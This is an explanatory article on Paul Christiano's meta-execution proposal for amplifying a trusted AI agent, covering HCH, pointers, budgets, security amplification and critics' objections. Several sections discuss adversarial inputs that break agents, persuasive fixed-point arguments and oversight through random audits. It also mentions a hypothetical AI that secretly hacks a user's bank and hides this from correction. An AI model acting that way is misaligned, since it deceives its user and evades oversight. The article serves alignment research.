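# Paul Christiano's meta-execution proposal

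## The problem of making a trusted agent more capable

Meta-execution is a 2016 proposal by Paul Christiano in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. It addresses the fairly narrow engineering problem of how to assemble many copies of a trusted but not very capable AI system into a more capable one without losing whatever made the original trustworthy. Christiano suggests having the copies carry out the process of deciding in small steps, by answering questions about what should happen next, rather than asking any one copy for a decision. Each copy sees only a short message with pointers to the rest of the information.

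Christiano was then close to finishing a doctorate in learning theory and was writing on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which the Future of Life Institute supported with a grant. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP.

The proposal is spread over several short blog posts, most of which were published twice. On 29 January 2016 Christiano defined HCH, an idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. In a post on 26 October 2016 he already proposed meta-execution as a way to achieve security amplification, which means making it harder to find an input on which an agent behaves badly. His post describing meta-execution itself, from the same year, builds on his earlier idea of annotated functional programming, a way of passing data around as nested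 messages. Many readers know the posts from the Iterated Amplification sequence on the AI Alignment Forum, which reprinted the one on HCH in November 2018 and those on security amplification and meta-execution in February 2019.

### What Christiano wants from Meta(A)

The proposal starts with an efficient agent, A, that competently pursues some values. The goal is to use copies of A to build an agent, Meta(A), that has the same values but is more powerful and more robust than A.

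Meta(A) should be "more powerful" than A, meaning that it can manage tasks A cannot, and "more robust", meaning that it is harder to trick or break. Most of the difficulty is in keeping "the same values", because a group of well-meaning agents can do things that none of them would endorse. Alex Zhu gives an example in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal, and another group pursues that subgoal competently without understanding its purpose, say by counting every view three times, so the result is useless to the operator even though every agent did its job.

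An agent has the right values in Christiano's sense if it is trying to do what its user wants. It doesn't need a correct list of everything humans care about. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that Christiano partly reviewed, gives the example of a user who wants a wall painted blue. The agent's goal should be to paint the wall whatever colour the user wants, and working out that this is blue is part of the job. An agent that guesses the wrong colour has made a mistake but is still aligned in this sense.

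So Meta(A) must keep trying to help the same user. Zhu doubts that even this goal is enough, since a wish passed down through a hundred layers of delegation will probably be distorted. Christiano hopes to preserve something closer to helpfulness combined with great caution about whether one is actually helping. He calls this corrigibility, which roughly means trying to help the user while keeping the user in control. He hopes that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more corrigible, which would shrink errors from one layer to the next. This is an intuition, and Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if it were false.

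Designers begin with a weak agent because people can check it. If designers limit how long the agent may reflect before it answers, they can hope to recognise anything dangerous it comes up with. But they can't leave it weak. Christiano expects that if safe systems do much worse than unsafe ones, competitive pressure will push people towards the unsafe ones.

### Amplification, distillation and the loop

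Amplification means using many calls to an agent to build a slower system that is more capable than the agent alone. The simplest versions need no AI. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from a non-profit that worked on Christiano's ideas, takes as its agent a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for each task. One call to H solves whatever a person can solve in 15 minutes. With more calls, the workers can form a relay, in which each gets the problem, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. For three calls on a problem x, this looks like

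f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where the innermost worker goes first, with two calls still to come, and the outermost gives the final answer.

Workers can also delegate parts of the problem. Ought's example is the product 351 × 5019. A worker could ask three others for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, receive 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and add them up to get 1,761,669. Any of the three could split their part further. The worker at the top only needs to see how to divide the problem and combine the results.

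Amplification is slow, and repeating it makes it much slower. Suppose one amplified decision takes 1,000 calls to A. To amplify again, the designers treat the whole amplified system as the new agent and call it 1,000 times, which takes a million calls to A. After a third round, a single decision takes a billion calls.

Distillation avoids this growth in calls by training a fast model to reproduce what the slow amplified system does. Suppose the designers collect 100,000 amplified decisions as training examples, at 1,000 calls each. That takes 100 million calls, plus the compute for training. The new model then gives its answer in one call. If that call uses about as much compute as a call to A did, the next round also takes the equivalent of 100 million calls, rather than 1,000 times as many. Three rounds take 300 million, which is fewer than a single third-round decision would have taken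 without distillation, and the final model can make any number of decisions at one call each.

Iterated amplification is the alternation of these two steps, with each trained model as the building block of the next round. The 2020 summary puts the bookkeeping in symbols. An agent starts at ability X. Amplification adds some amount a, distillation loses some amount d because the fast model is an imperfect copy, and the agent ends the round at X + a − d. The loop makes progress only while a is larger than d. (The talk of rounds is a simplification. Christiano's comment on the summary was that the iteration should run alongside ordinary machine learning training and take exactly as long as the training does.)

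According to Zhu, losing some capability in distillation helps with oversight. The new agent, trained to copy the amplified version of A, is stronger than A but much weaker than that version, so the amplified version can inspect its work and recognise a subversive plan. Thorough inspection takes a lot of resources, so it happens at random, with a heavy penalty for failing, as in a tax audit.

The loop resembles how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved. A search that consulted the program's neural network many times found better moves than the network did alone, and training then taught the network to pick those moves directly. Zhu thinks people take this comparison too far. If distillation were only imitation, small alignment errors might pile up over a hundred rounds, so the plan also includes rewards that the amplified system helps to set, questions to the new model about its own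 reasoning, and attempts to provoke it into bad behaviour.

### HCH and strong HCH

If every distillation were perfect, this loop would lead to an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

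The link to the loop is easiest to see in the version that relies on imitation. A first model learns to answer as Hugh does alone. Hugh then answers questions with that model's help, and a second model trained on the results learns to imitate a Hugh who has assistants. A third model, trained on Hugh's work with the second, imitates a Hugh whose assistants have assistants. Each round adds one layer to the tree, with HCH as the limit, while Hugh himself gets no smarter.

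The definition is circular for some ways of using the machine. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, there is an infinite chain of Hughs and none of them does any work. But if he answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions, the copies can pass their answers back up. A Hugh who cannot prove a theorem may notice that three lemmas would be enough and ask for a proof of each, and the copy who receives the first lemma may do the same. When the questions don't keep getting smaller, the definition may not determine a single answer. One reader worried about an HCH that returns a message which brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same message, since this would also satisfy the definition.

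Nobody knows how much such a tree could do. One guess in the discussion under the HCH post was that ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work, so the total labour is hardly the problem. Someone doubted the guess in reply, on the grounds that one day isn't enough for anybody to become fluent in calculus and no member of the tree gets a second day. The whole approach assumes that understanding can exist in the tree when it exists in none of its members.

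That guess depended on the people in the tree being allowed to use pointers, which are references they can pass on without looking at the contents. In the plain version of HCH, which readers later called weak HCH, a copy answers one question and then disappears. Strong HCH lets a person point to a particular copy and send it follow-up messages. In Ought's description, creating an agent returns a pointer, @1, to a copy that has read nothing yet. Sending @1 a message returns a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after the exchange. A follow-up goes to @2, which remembers the earlier question. Someone who wants a fresh opinion can message @1 again, because it has no memory of the exchange.

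Suppose Hugh is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. In weak HCH, he can ask one copy about the risks, but if the reply is unclear, he has to explain everything again to another copy. In strong HCH, he can ask the first copy what it meant. He can also put the pointer @2 into a message to someone else, who can then question the first copy directly. Christiano came to use plain "HCH" for this stronger version, which has confused a fair number of readers.

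Follow-up messages have drawbacks. One critic pointed out, with some justification, that once the assistants are stronger than Hugh, he could keep talking to the same one, and it is then unclear what his managing contributes. A copy in a long conversation also sees a great deal, and the work was divided partly so that each copy would see little.

### Where meta-execution fits

In strong HCH, an agent still reads the question it has to answer. Meta-execution puts the question behind pointers and has a tree of agents work out what an agent facing that question should do. Many copies of the agent therefore contribute to even a single decision, and each sees only a fragment of the question.

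Christiano summarises meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus "a level of indirection". In *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, Liam Donovan guessed that without the indirection, the tree would start from the specific question at hand rather than the general question of what the agent should do. He asked whether the first two ingredients mainly provide capability and the indirection mainly provides security. Ought's account suggests that he was mostly right, since a tree of Hs may be able toSafely analyse piece by piece something that would make H malfunction if read whole. But the division is less clean than his question implies, because Ought says indirection also saves work. A step that someone took without looking behind a pointer remains valid whatever is behind it, so the system can reuse that step.

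Christiano presented meta-execution as a candidate for the amplification step in the loop. In a roundup of his recent posts, he called it his "current leading contender" for amplifying both security and capability, but added that it was "totally unclear how well it can work".

A reader of the meta-execution post asked about an apparent mismatch with iterated amplification. Meta-execution seems to use amplification to act in the world directly, whereas iterated amplification uses it to produce a training signal for a distilled agent, which then acts. The post does describe acting directly, since the system interprets the agents' answer as an action and carries it out, with no training involved. But the same answer can also be used as a target for training a faster model. Christiano has this use in mind in his writing on security amplification, where rounds of amplification alternate with imitation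 or reinforcement learning.

A system that acts directly must make all its calls for every decision, 1,000 of them in the example above, but it gets the amplified answer itself. A distilled model needs those calls only during training, but afterwards it gives only an approximation of that answer. It may also pick up new weaknesses from the learning process. These would need a separate remedy, since Christiano states explicitly that security amplification removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human.

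## How meta-execution carries out a decision

### Keeping the data out of the text

Some tasks, such as Ought's example of sorting a list of a million elements, are too big for a short-lived agent even to read. If agents can only pass each other plain text, no one can give the first agent the list, however well the agents could divide the work.

Meta-execution builds on an earlier idea, annotated functional programming, which avoids this problem by separating a request from the data it mentions. It borrows from functional programming, in which programs compute new values from old ones and never alter existing ones. The basic unit is a term, a phrase in ordinary language with slots for other terms, such as "the product of [] and []". An agent working on a term sees a view of it in which tokens replace large arguments.

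Ought illustrates this with the earlier multiplication example. Instead of asking "What is 300 * 5019?", a worker asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the brackets turn each number into a separate message. The next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?". She can expand #2 to see 5019, or pass #1 on unopened, for instance by asking somebody else "Is #1 equal to 1?". Ought (2018) pointed out in a talk that answers need the same treatment. If a worker delegates the writing of an essay about architecture, the essay is too long to return as plain text, but the reply can contain a pointer to it.

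The scheme assumes that if each step looks correct to the agent who takes it, the steps add up to a correct answer. This holds for multiplication, but is less certain for a question such as how to do the most good with $100,000, one of Ought's sample tasks. Ought worries that a large computation could go wrong even if every step looked right to the worker who took it. It suggests a command, "reflect", that returns a pointer to the whole tree of questions and answers. Workers can then ask about the computation itself, such as whether any part of it searched through more than a million options. But they have to answer such questions by the same piecemeal methods, and the tree may be much larger than the original task. Ought concedes that a system may already need to be good at this kind of reasoning before "reflect" can help it improve.

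### From a question to an action

In meta-execution, agents work with messages. A message is a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. Since those messages can contain pointers too, a tree of messages can represent an object of any size. The process starts from a tree with this text at its root:

What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?

Here [red] leads to whatever the agent remembers and [blue] to what it has just received. The system spawns a new agent and gives it this message. Christiano calls the human or model that takes each small step the meta-executor, and there are four things it can do:

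- look at another part of the tree by following a pointer
- spawn a new agent and get a pointer to it
- send a message to an agent and see the reply
- reply, which ends its own work on the question

A reply normally goes to the agent that asked the question. The first agent has no agent above it, so its reply goes to the surrounding program and determines what the whole system does.

Messages and agents never change. As in strong HCH, asking agent A a question leaves A unchanged and creates a new agent, A′, that remembers the exchange. Likewise, an agent who has to sort a list returns a pointer to a new, sorted list, and the old pointer still refers to the unsorted one. Replacing the 3 in the list 7, 3, 5 with a 4 requires a new list, which can share the part of the old one that contains only the 5.

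Christiano assumes a digital A, which the system can copy freely. Human workers are harder to use because nobody can save a worker's state of mind and return to it later. Ought works around this by letting different people handle different messages to the same pointer, hoping that the notes on the screen put them in roughly the same frame of mind. In its 2018 talk, Ought made this precise by treating the human as a function with no memory. The function takes a context, which is a fixed snapshot of everything on the worker's screen, and returns an action. A second function takes the context and the action and returns new contexts. If the action is to ask a sub-question, it returns two contexts, one for the worker who asked and one for the worker who has to answer.

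The surrounding program then has to turn the final reply into something it can carry out. It is ordinary software and can't interpret free text full of pointers, so it asks more specific questions. It starts with "What string should the agent output?" and afterwards asks what state the agent should end up in. To read the string, it asks for the first character, then for the string without that character, and so on. It also asks for each character's ASCII code, the number computers use to represent it, which is 51 for "3". To read that number, it can ask whether the number is zero and whether it is even.

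Christiano stops there, but the program could work out the whole number by asking the same two questions about half the number, rounded down, and repeating this until it reaches zero. For 51 that takes 13 yes-or-no answers. The program therefore only has to recognize "yes" and "no", and it can ask again if it gets any other reply. The new state doesn't need to be converted this way because it is already a message, and it replaces [red] in the next decision.

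Nothing so far guarantees that the agents ever finish, so Christiano adds a budget. The first agent gets, say, a billion operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation, and replying uses none. An agent that sends a message must also give the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient can return what it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply at once, though it may reply that it needs more and explain why. Ought also wants such limits for theoretical reasons. Nobody can build the unlimited tree, and Ought would like a guarantee that some finite amount of computation is enough to reach any achievable quality of answer.

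### Finding the smallest of three numbers

Take the list 7, 3, 5, stored as a linked list, in which each message contains a pointer to one element and a pointer to the rest:

```
[white]  = "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]"
[purple] = "the list with first element [orange] and remaining elements [grey]"
[grey]   = "the list whose only element is [brown]"
[green]  = "7"     [orange] = "3"     [brown] = "5"
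```

Agent 1 receives the question "What is the smallest element of [white]?". It looks at [white], sees two more pointers, and asks a fresh copy, agent 2, for the smallest element of [purple]. Agent 2 does the same with the shorter list and asks agent 3 about [grey]. Agent 3 finds only one element and replies "[brown]".

Agent 2 now has two candidates, [orange] and [brown], and asks agent 4 which leads to the smaller number. Agent 4 looks at both, sees 3 and 5, and replies "[orange]". Agent 2 passes this up to agent 1, who asks agent 5 to compare [green] with [orange]. Agent 5 sees 7 and 3 and replies "[orange]", which agent 1 returns as the answer.

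| Agent | Job | Looks | Messages sent | Numbers seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smallest of [white] | 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | smallest of [purple] | 1 | 2 | none |
| 3 | smallest of [grey] | 1 | 0 | none |
| 4 | compare [orange] and [brown] | 2 | 0 | 3 and 5 |
| 5 | compare [green] and [orange] | 2 | 0 | 7 and 3 |

Only the two agents who compare ever see a number. Agent 1 is responsible for the answer and doesn't know what it is.

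The seven looks and four messages make 11 operations. A list with one element takes one operation, and each further element adds five: one look at the list, two messages, and two looks by the agent that does the comparison. A list of n elements therefore takes 5n − 4 operations. A million elements take just under five million, so a budget of a billion is ample.

Agent 1 can't tell how long the list is when it gives agent 2 part of its budget. Its best policy is to keep three operations for the final comparison and give agent 2 the rest, since agent 2 can return what it doesn't use. If agent 1 gives agent 2 only five operations when the job takes six, agents 2 and 3 can still do their part, but agent 4 has only one operation left. It sees the 3 but doesn't have enough operations to look at the 5, so it has to reply that it ran out of operations.

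Agents 1, 2 and 3 never looked at a number, so a system could reuse their steps for the list 8, 2, 6 and redo only the comparisons. Ought's *Patchwork*, a later test program, stores steps for reuse.

The same few operations are enough to run any algorithm. Ought notes that each worker could carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. In the 2018 talk, Ought concluded that if the workers can't solve a problem, it must be because people who each work for a few minutes can't come up with the right program together, since the framework could run it. The program is obvious for finding the smallest number, but much less so for an essay about architecture.

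More steps also mean more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets one operation in 10,000 wrong would make about 500 mistakes on the million-element list.

### The level of indirection

Agent 1 couldn't see the numbers, but it read its question and knew it was looking for the smallest element of something. In full meta-execution, the question is also behind a pointer.

Ought defines meta-execution by substitution. M(H) stands for any mechanism M that works by calling a human, H. Each call gives H some context, such as a question, and H returns an action, such as a sub-question to ask. Meta-execution replaces H in these calls with a stand-in, X. When X receives a context, it creates a new task, "What action should we take in context #1?", and gives that task to M(H). The result is M(M(H)). People still do all the thinking, but each choice they make is now a small step towards deciding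 on an action.

In Ought's illustration, pointer #1 leads to "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Pointer #2 leads to a word that starts with letter #4, and #4 leads to "R". To get the second letter, someone has to look behind #5 and then #6, which leads to "e". If each look counts as one operation, reading "Re" (presumably the beginning of "Read") takes five operations.

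In the list example, a separate tree of agents would work out that agent 1 should start by looking at [white], another tree would work out what it should do next, and so on. The five agents take 18 actions between them, counting the replies and two free spawns. (Agents 1 and 2 need to spawn only once each, because each can send both of its messages to the same copy, which never changes.) If working out each action took 1,000 calls, finding the smallest of three numbers would take 18,000 calls. Using so many calls makes sense only if a context is too large for one person to read, or if there is a reason one person shouldn't read all of it.

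Christiano writes the scheme in one line of code as Meta(HCH(A, n)). HCH(A, n) is a tree of copies of A with a budget of n operations, and Meta queries that tree to decide what to do. The result behaves like a single agent and corresponds to Ought's X. Ought's description is compatible with Christiano's but goes one step further, using X inside another tree.

Readers found the indirection hard to grasp. Donovan, who was trying to understand iterated amplification in depth, called meta-execution "especially confusing". The list example shows the scheme as he pictured it, without the indirection, because agent 1 started from "What is the smallest element of [white]?". With the indirection, the first agent starts from the question about states and inputs, which is worded the same for every task, and the question about the list is somewhere behind [blue]. I suspect this difference is easy to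 miss because both versions hide things behind pointers.

Even people who knew the field well were unsure what role meta-execution played. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah described it as a component that other approaches could use when a question is too big for one agent to read. A reader objected that Christiano seemed to present it as a complete implementation, and Shah conceded that his description actually fitted annotated functional programming and the indirection. In an exchange collected in *All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*, Donovan then asked whether meta-execution was essentially a more sophisticated way of amplifying capability. Shah replied, "I maybe think so?"

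### Why nothing is allowed to change

Meta-execution closely resembles Lisp, a programming language built around functions. Christiano admits that many other models of computation look equally suitable at first. In early October 2016 he had sketched one where agents shared a large external memory and could run programs on it.

Christiano objects to designs with changeable data because they require the parts of a program to share expectations about which data each part may change and when. These expectations differ from one program to the next, so there is no general rule for when an agent should change something. The designers would have to build the right expectations into the initial agent and could not change them later.

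Suppose the agents kept the list 7, 3, 5 in shared memory, and agent 1 sorted it in place to find the smallest element. This may do no harm if the numbers are the weights of three parcels. But if they are a patient's pain scores on three successive days, the other agents can no longer tell which score belongs to which day, and agent 1's question contained no warning against sorting them. If the data can't be changed, agent 1 only has to decide what to reply. Christiano thinks that we already have an implicit idea of what makes a reply accurate and helpful, and that this is all the agents need. Ought gives a similar reason for its own functional design, which reduces the worker's duty to one instruction: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

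Christiano overstates this when he concludes that an agent never needs to know how an object will be used. What counts as helpful often depends on the use. In an example from Ought, a worker needs to report a size but doesn't know which unit the asker wants. Ought's solution is to let the worker inspect the computation that led to the question. The agents who counted every YouTube view three times had a worse version of the same problem.

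The functional design does limit the damage from a bad reply, though, because the reply goes only to the agent who asked for it, and that agent can question it or ask another copy. With shared memory, a bad change can affect agents who have never heard of the agent who made it. This seems to me a better argument for the functional design than the one about expectations. It is close to Ought's remark that the intended behaviour becomes unclear once changes can have distant effects that bypass the parent.

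Meta-execution can be varied more than Christiano thought. He doubted that one could change the scheme much without making it uglier, and invited readers to suggest something comparably natural. Ought describes a version in which workers may overwrite notes, but only in their current workspace. The drawback is that a worker who takes over sees the latest notes but not how they came about.

A more ambitious version keeps every workspace open after it has produced an answer, so that later workers can improve the answer. If they change it, the system marks the workspace that used it as stale, and someone looks at that workspace again. This addresses a weakness of the purely functional scheme, where an agent's answer is final. But it needs a way to choose which workspace to revise next, and Ought had only a tentative idea of how budgets would work.

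Contact with the outside world is harder to include in meta-execution, because every message changes the conversation with a user, and several agents writing to the same user would interfere with each other. One of Ought's proposals is a pointer that nobody can copy. An agent who passes the pointer on loses it. Sending a message through the pointer uses it up and returns the user's answer along with a new pointer.

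The other proposal is built into Christiano's root question. The agents receive pointers to the conversation so far and the current state, and decide on one message and one new state without dealing with the user directly. When the user answers, the system starts again from the root with the longer transcript. Redoing every step for each message would be very wasteful, so Ought suggests tracking which steps depended on the transcript and redoing only those.

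## What is gained and lost when no one sees the whole input

When each agent sees only a small piece of the input, the group has to do a lot of work that a single reader could skip. Christiano accepts this extra work mainly for security. Some inputs make a person behave badly every time, whether through trickery, threats or a bug in the interface, and a model that learns to imitate the person also learns to fail on those inputs. In *Universality and security amplification*, a later version of his argument, he calls such an input an attack and distinguishes it from bad luck. If a copy of him has a destructive urge one day in a million, a large group of copies can outvote it. But if a clever argument persuades a copy to sabotage the group, showing the same argument to ten copies would persuade all ten.

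### What an attacker has to overcome

Christiano wants each round of security amplification to multiply the attacker's work. If each round doubles the work of finding an attack, thirty rounds make it about a billion times as much. If each round only adds the original amount of work again, thirty rounds make it 31 times as much, which wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

Meta-execution might make it harder to attack a system through its input, because most agents in the tree never see anything the attacker wrote. They see messages from other agents, who chose how to split up the input and describe the parts, and who try not to write anything that would make another agent malfunction. An attacker who controls the input therefore has to steer all these choices as well. Only the agents who open the smallest pieces read the attacker's own words, and each reads only a few of them.

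None of this helps an agent that fails on a good share of random inputs. Christiano thinks people are secure enough to serve as a starting point, because other people can't reliably exploit them. In 2016 he applied the idea to three kinds of attack, in a discussion he called informal and rambling.

### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Suppose an agent fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Under meta-execution, the agents receive something like "the sentence with list of words [x]", and each word goes to a separate copy that can answer questions about it. Other agents use the answers to build a description of the meaning, such as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". Christiano thinks a group could understand a sentence this way without any member reading it or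 imagining its letters.

Doing this for a message of a thousand words takes less work than it might seem, because one round only has to split the message into sentences. Another round can make the handling of each sentence safer by splitting it into words.

The agents also write to each other, and an attacker could choose an input that leads one of them to write the phrase. Christiano proposes that the agents vary their behaviour at random. The attacker then has to make an agent likely to produce a particular odd phrase despite the randomness, which is probably much harder than typing it. The phrase may still turn up by accident in a long computation, but voting can deal with accidents. The defence doesn't work for common phrases. Christiano doesn't try to protect an agent that breaks down at the words "one more", since it was never secure enough.

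Splitting sentences into words doesn't help when the danger is in their meaning. Christiano imagines arguments from an intelligence more powerful than any human, some of which might convince people of almost anything. The group eventually has to evaluate such an argument, and it could do this abstractly, by asking "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" for each step and then whether that sequence of steps ought to convince anyone. If a bad argument still gets through, either one of the steps contained something unreasonably persuasive, in which case another round can divide that step further, or the group misjudged the sequence as a whole.

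Christiano concedes that one case of the second possibility could defeat the scheme. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces the group, and the group might also find its evaluation of that argument convincing, as well as its evaluation of that evaluation, and so on. He calls this a fixed point because further amplification leaves the argument as convincing as before. Finding an attack would never be harder than finding one such argument, no matter how many rounds of amplification the designers ran.

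Christiano doubts that a plainly wrong argument could survive every level of scrutiny, because surviving would suggest that it convinces people for reasons they endorse. He also found it hard to construct a plausible example, but this is weak evidence because he wants protection from attackers smarter than he is.

Christiano's third case is a question that a person can answer intuitively in twenty seconds but can't explain. Most such intuitions may be sound, but an attacker could make an important decision depend on a bad one. He mentions a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and give an irrational answer. The group can't examine how the intuition works, but it can ask the question again with different details, look for reasons to distrust this reaction, or treat the panic as one piece of evidence rather than as an instruction.

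If an attack gets past all these checks, Christiano is not sure that what it exploits should be called a "vulnerability". He says much the same about the fixed point. This is a little convenient, since the choice of word doesn't reduce the harm to a user whose system has done something terrible.

The group may also be vulnerable even when none of its members has been corrupted. One critic argued that, because the agents can carry out any algorithm, an input might contain a program that they run collectively. Attackers exploit ordinary software in a similar way by chaining together harmless fragments of its existing code. The researcher William Saunders added that agents who see less may find it harder to notice such an input. The system as a whole could then lose some of the security that its members gain.

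### How small the pieces have to be

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 post saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can’t work". He doesn't explain why in the note or in *Universality and security amplification*. His argument in the second post has five requirements, though, and meta-execution meets only the first, a procedure for breaking queries down. The argument also needs a measure of complexity, a reason to think that the pieces are simpler than the whole, evidence that the simplest pieces are safe, and a reason to think that a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. He may have meant only that meta-execution can't work without these other four.

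To measure complexity, he imagines picking queries at random by a mixture of strategies, none of them malicious. Half the time, he picks a query and then selects one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability of ending up with query Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a query that comes up once in 100 million draws has a complexity of about 27 bits.

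A subquery is simpler than the original query if enough different queries lead to it. "When did [a] happen?" is useful for finding out whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, but also whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each query has N subqueries, then

μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum runs over all the queries Qᵢ that lead to the subquery Q′. Take N = 16 and suppose that 100 equally likely queries lead to the same subquery. The subquery is then more than 100/32, or about three, times as likely as any one of them, which makes it simpler by at least 1.6 bits. If only ten queries lead to it, the formula guarantees nothing. Christiano puts the requirement as a loss of information: with 16 subqueries, each must throw out about five bits about the original query. He warns that "there’s no way that this is the right definition to use", so the derivation mainly shows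 what kind of proof he is looking for.

The simplest pieces also have to be safe. Christiano estimates that one person generating a query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce two million. If they look for attacks, he expects them to succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Testing the equivalent of 10⁸ random queries therefore looks feasible. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

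In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders turns these guesses into limits on what an overseer, the person whose judgement the system relies on, may see. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much of the input as fits into somewhere between 15 minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a small finite set. A set of 10⁸ inputs corresponds to about 27 bits and a set of 10³⁰ to about 100, which is very little by everyday standards:

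| What the overseer sees | 10⁸ possible inputs (probably safe) | 10³⁰ possible inputs (probably unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

(Christiano's numbers refer to random queries, and Saunders reads them as sizes of a permitted set. The difference is small in practice, since random sampling mostly finds the common queries, and Christiano himself speaks of an overseer who can answer only the billion most common ones.)

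With so few possible inputs, someone could ask the overseer about every one in advance and store the answers in a lookup table, which could then replace the overseer. At Christiano's pace of one query every 30 seconds, 10⁸ answers would take 500 people a year. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a task can be done with many calls to such a table should also doubt that it can be done with a low-bandwidth overseer.

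Christiano likes this consequence because, if enough calls to the table can produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, the table is a small "core" of reasoning that researchers could study. Assuming amplification works well, he gave about a 50% chance that it would use a core people explicitly understand, and otherwise expected a messy one learned from humans. Saunders became more nervous about the approach. He had found it plausible when he pictured sensible people reading a problem and thinking about it, but Christiano was optimistic about the low-bandwidth version, in which no one does that.

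### Skills that work only on whole inputs

Wei Dai, one of the most persistent critics of the approach, starts from translation. Someone who knows French well can translate a sentence but can't inspect the connections in their brain that make this possible. The skill works only when they see the sentence. Christiano concedes the example, and it may be what he had in mind when he wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own. Dai's objection is that the skills which keep the system on the user's side are of the same kind:

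1. To divide up a request, an agent has to understand what the user means, know how to get it done, and try to help while keeping the user in control.
2. People do this partly with knowledge they can't put into words, for example when they form a picture of another person or weigh a request against that person's other concerns.
3. Like the translator's skill, this knowledge works only on the kind of input from which they learned it, namely a whole request with its context.
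4. In meta-execution nobody sees a whole request, and even the decision about how to divide it happens in small pieces. The system therefore can't use much of that knowledge.
5. It could learn the missing knowledge from texts, recordings or people outside the system. But if it exchanges large chunks with those people, it may corrupt them and then learn from corrupted people. If it uses small chunks, it loses the same knowledge again.

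Dai concludes that there is no clear way to learn corrigibility safely. The system would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. He also asks what purpose the early agents serve if they do little more than carry out literal instructions and the designers could use machine learning directly.

Christiano proposes to keep dividing tasks anyway. After enough rounds, the agent may know no French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. It then needs a good policy for using dictionaries and human experts without exposing itself to too much risk. Christiano claims only that this may isolate the danger from the agent's training, not that it eliminates the danger. The dilemma in Dai's fifth step remains, but the designers would face it later and in a different place.

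Dai also asked Christiano how small pieces could add up to a translation. Christiano's example was a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The agents try all 19 ways of cutting it in two, list the plausible meanings of each part, and then judge how plausible each combination is. He admitted that they would have to go much deeper to find a less obvious reading that Dai had in mind. Dai noted that they would also need to know linguistics, and could fail wherever the whole field has missed something. A machine translator that learns from pairs of sentences needs neither this analysis nor a knowledge of linguistics. Amplification may therefore require a machine to learn skills that are harder to learn than the one its designers want.

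Christiano's second reply is about what counts as a failure of alignment. Dai imagined that he asks an AI to make some money and it secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano regards this as a failure of competence, like painting the user's wall the wrong colour, and expects a reasonably competent AI to avoid such a crude mistake. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it.

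Christiano listed helping users to make better decisions and clarify their preferences among the properties of a corrigible agent. Dai took this to require a nearly human ability to understand the user. Christiano explained that he meant help to the best of the agent's abilities. The distinction is fair, but it weakens the promise, because an agent with poor abilities can meet that standard and still do a lot of damage. Christiano answered that a human-level AI built this way wouldn't necessarily understand people worse than a human assistant does.

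Christiano also described a game that suggested perception doesn't require a single observer. Two debaters argue in front of a judge about what is in a picture. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds of the game, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He thought amplification could follow the same steps in reverse, from the pixels to the cat.

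OpenAI tried a simpler version in which the judge is a program that has to guess the contents of an image from a few pixels that the debaters take turns revealing. OpenAI compared this with revealing randomly selected pixels, an easy standard to beat. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* adds a comparison with consultancy, where the judge has a single adviser with no opponent, and gives every method the same number of cells to reveal. This better tests whether the argument between the debaters contributes anything.

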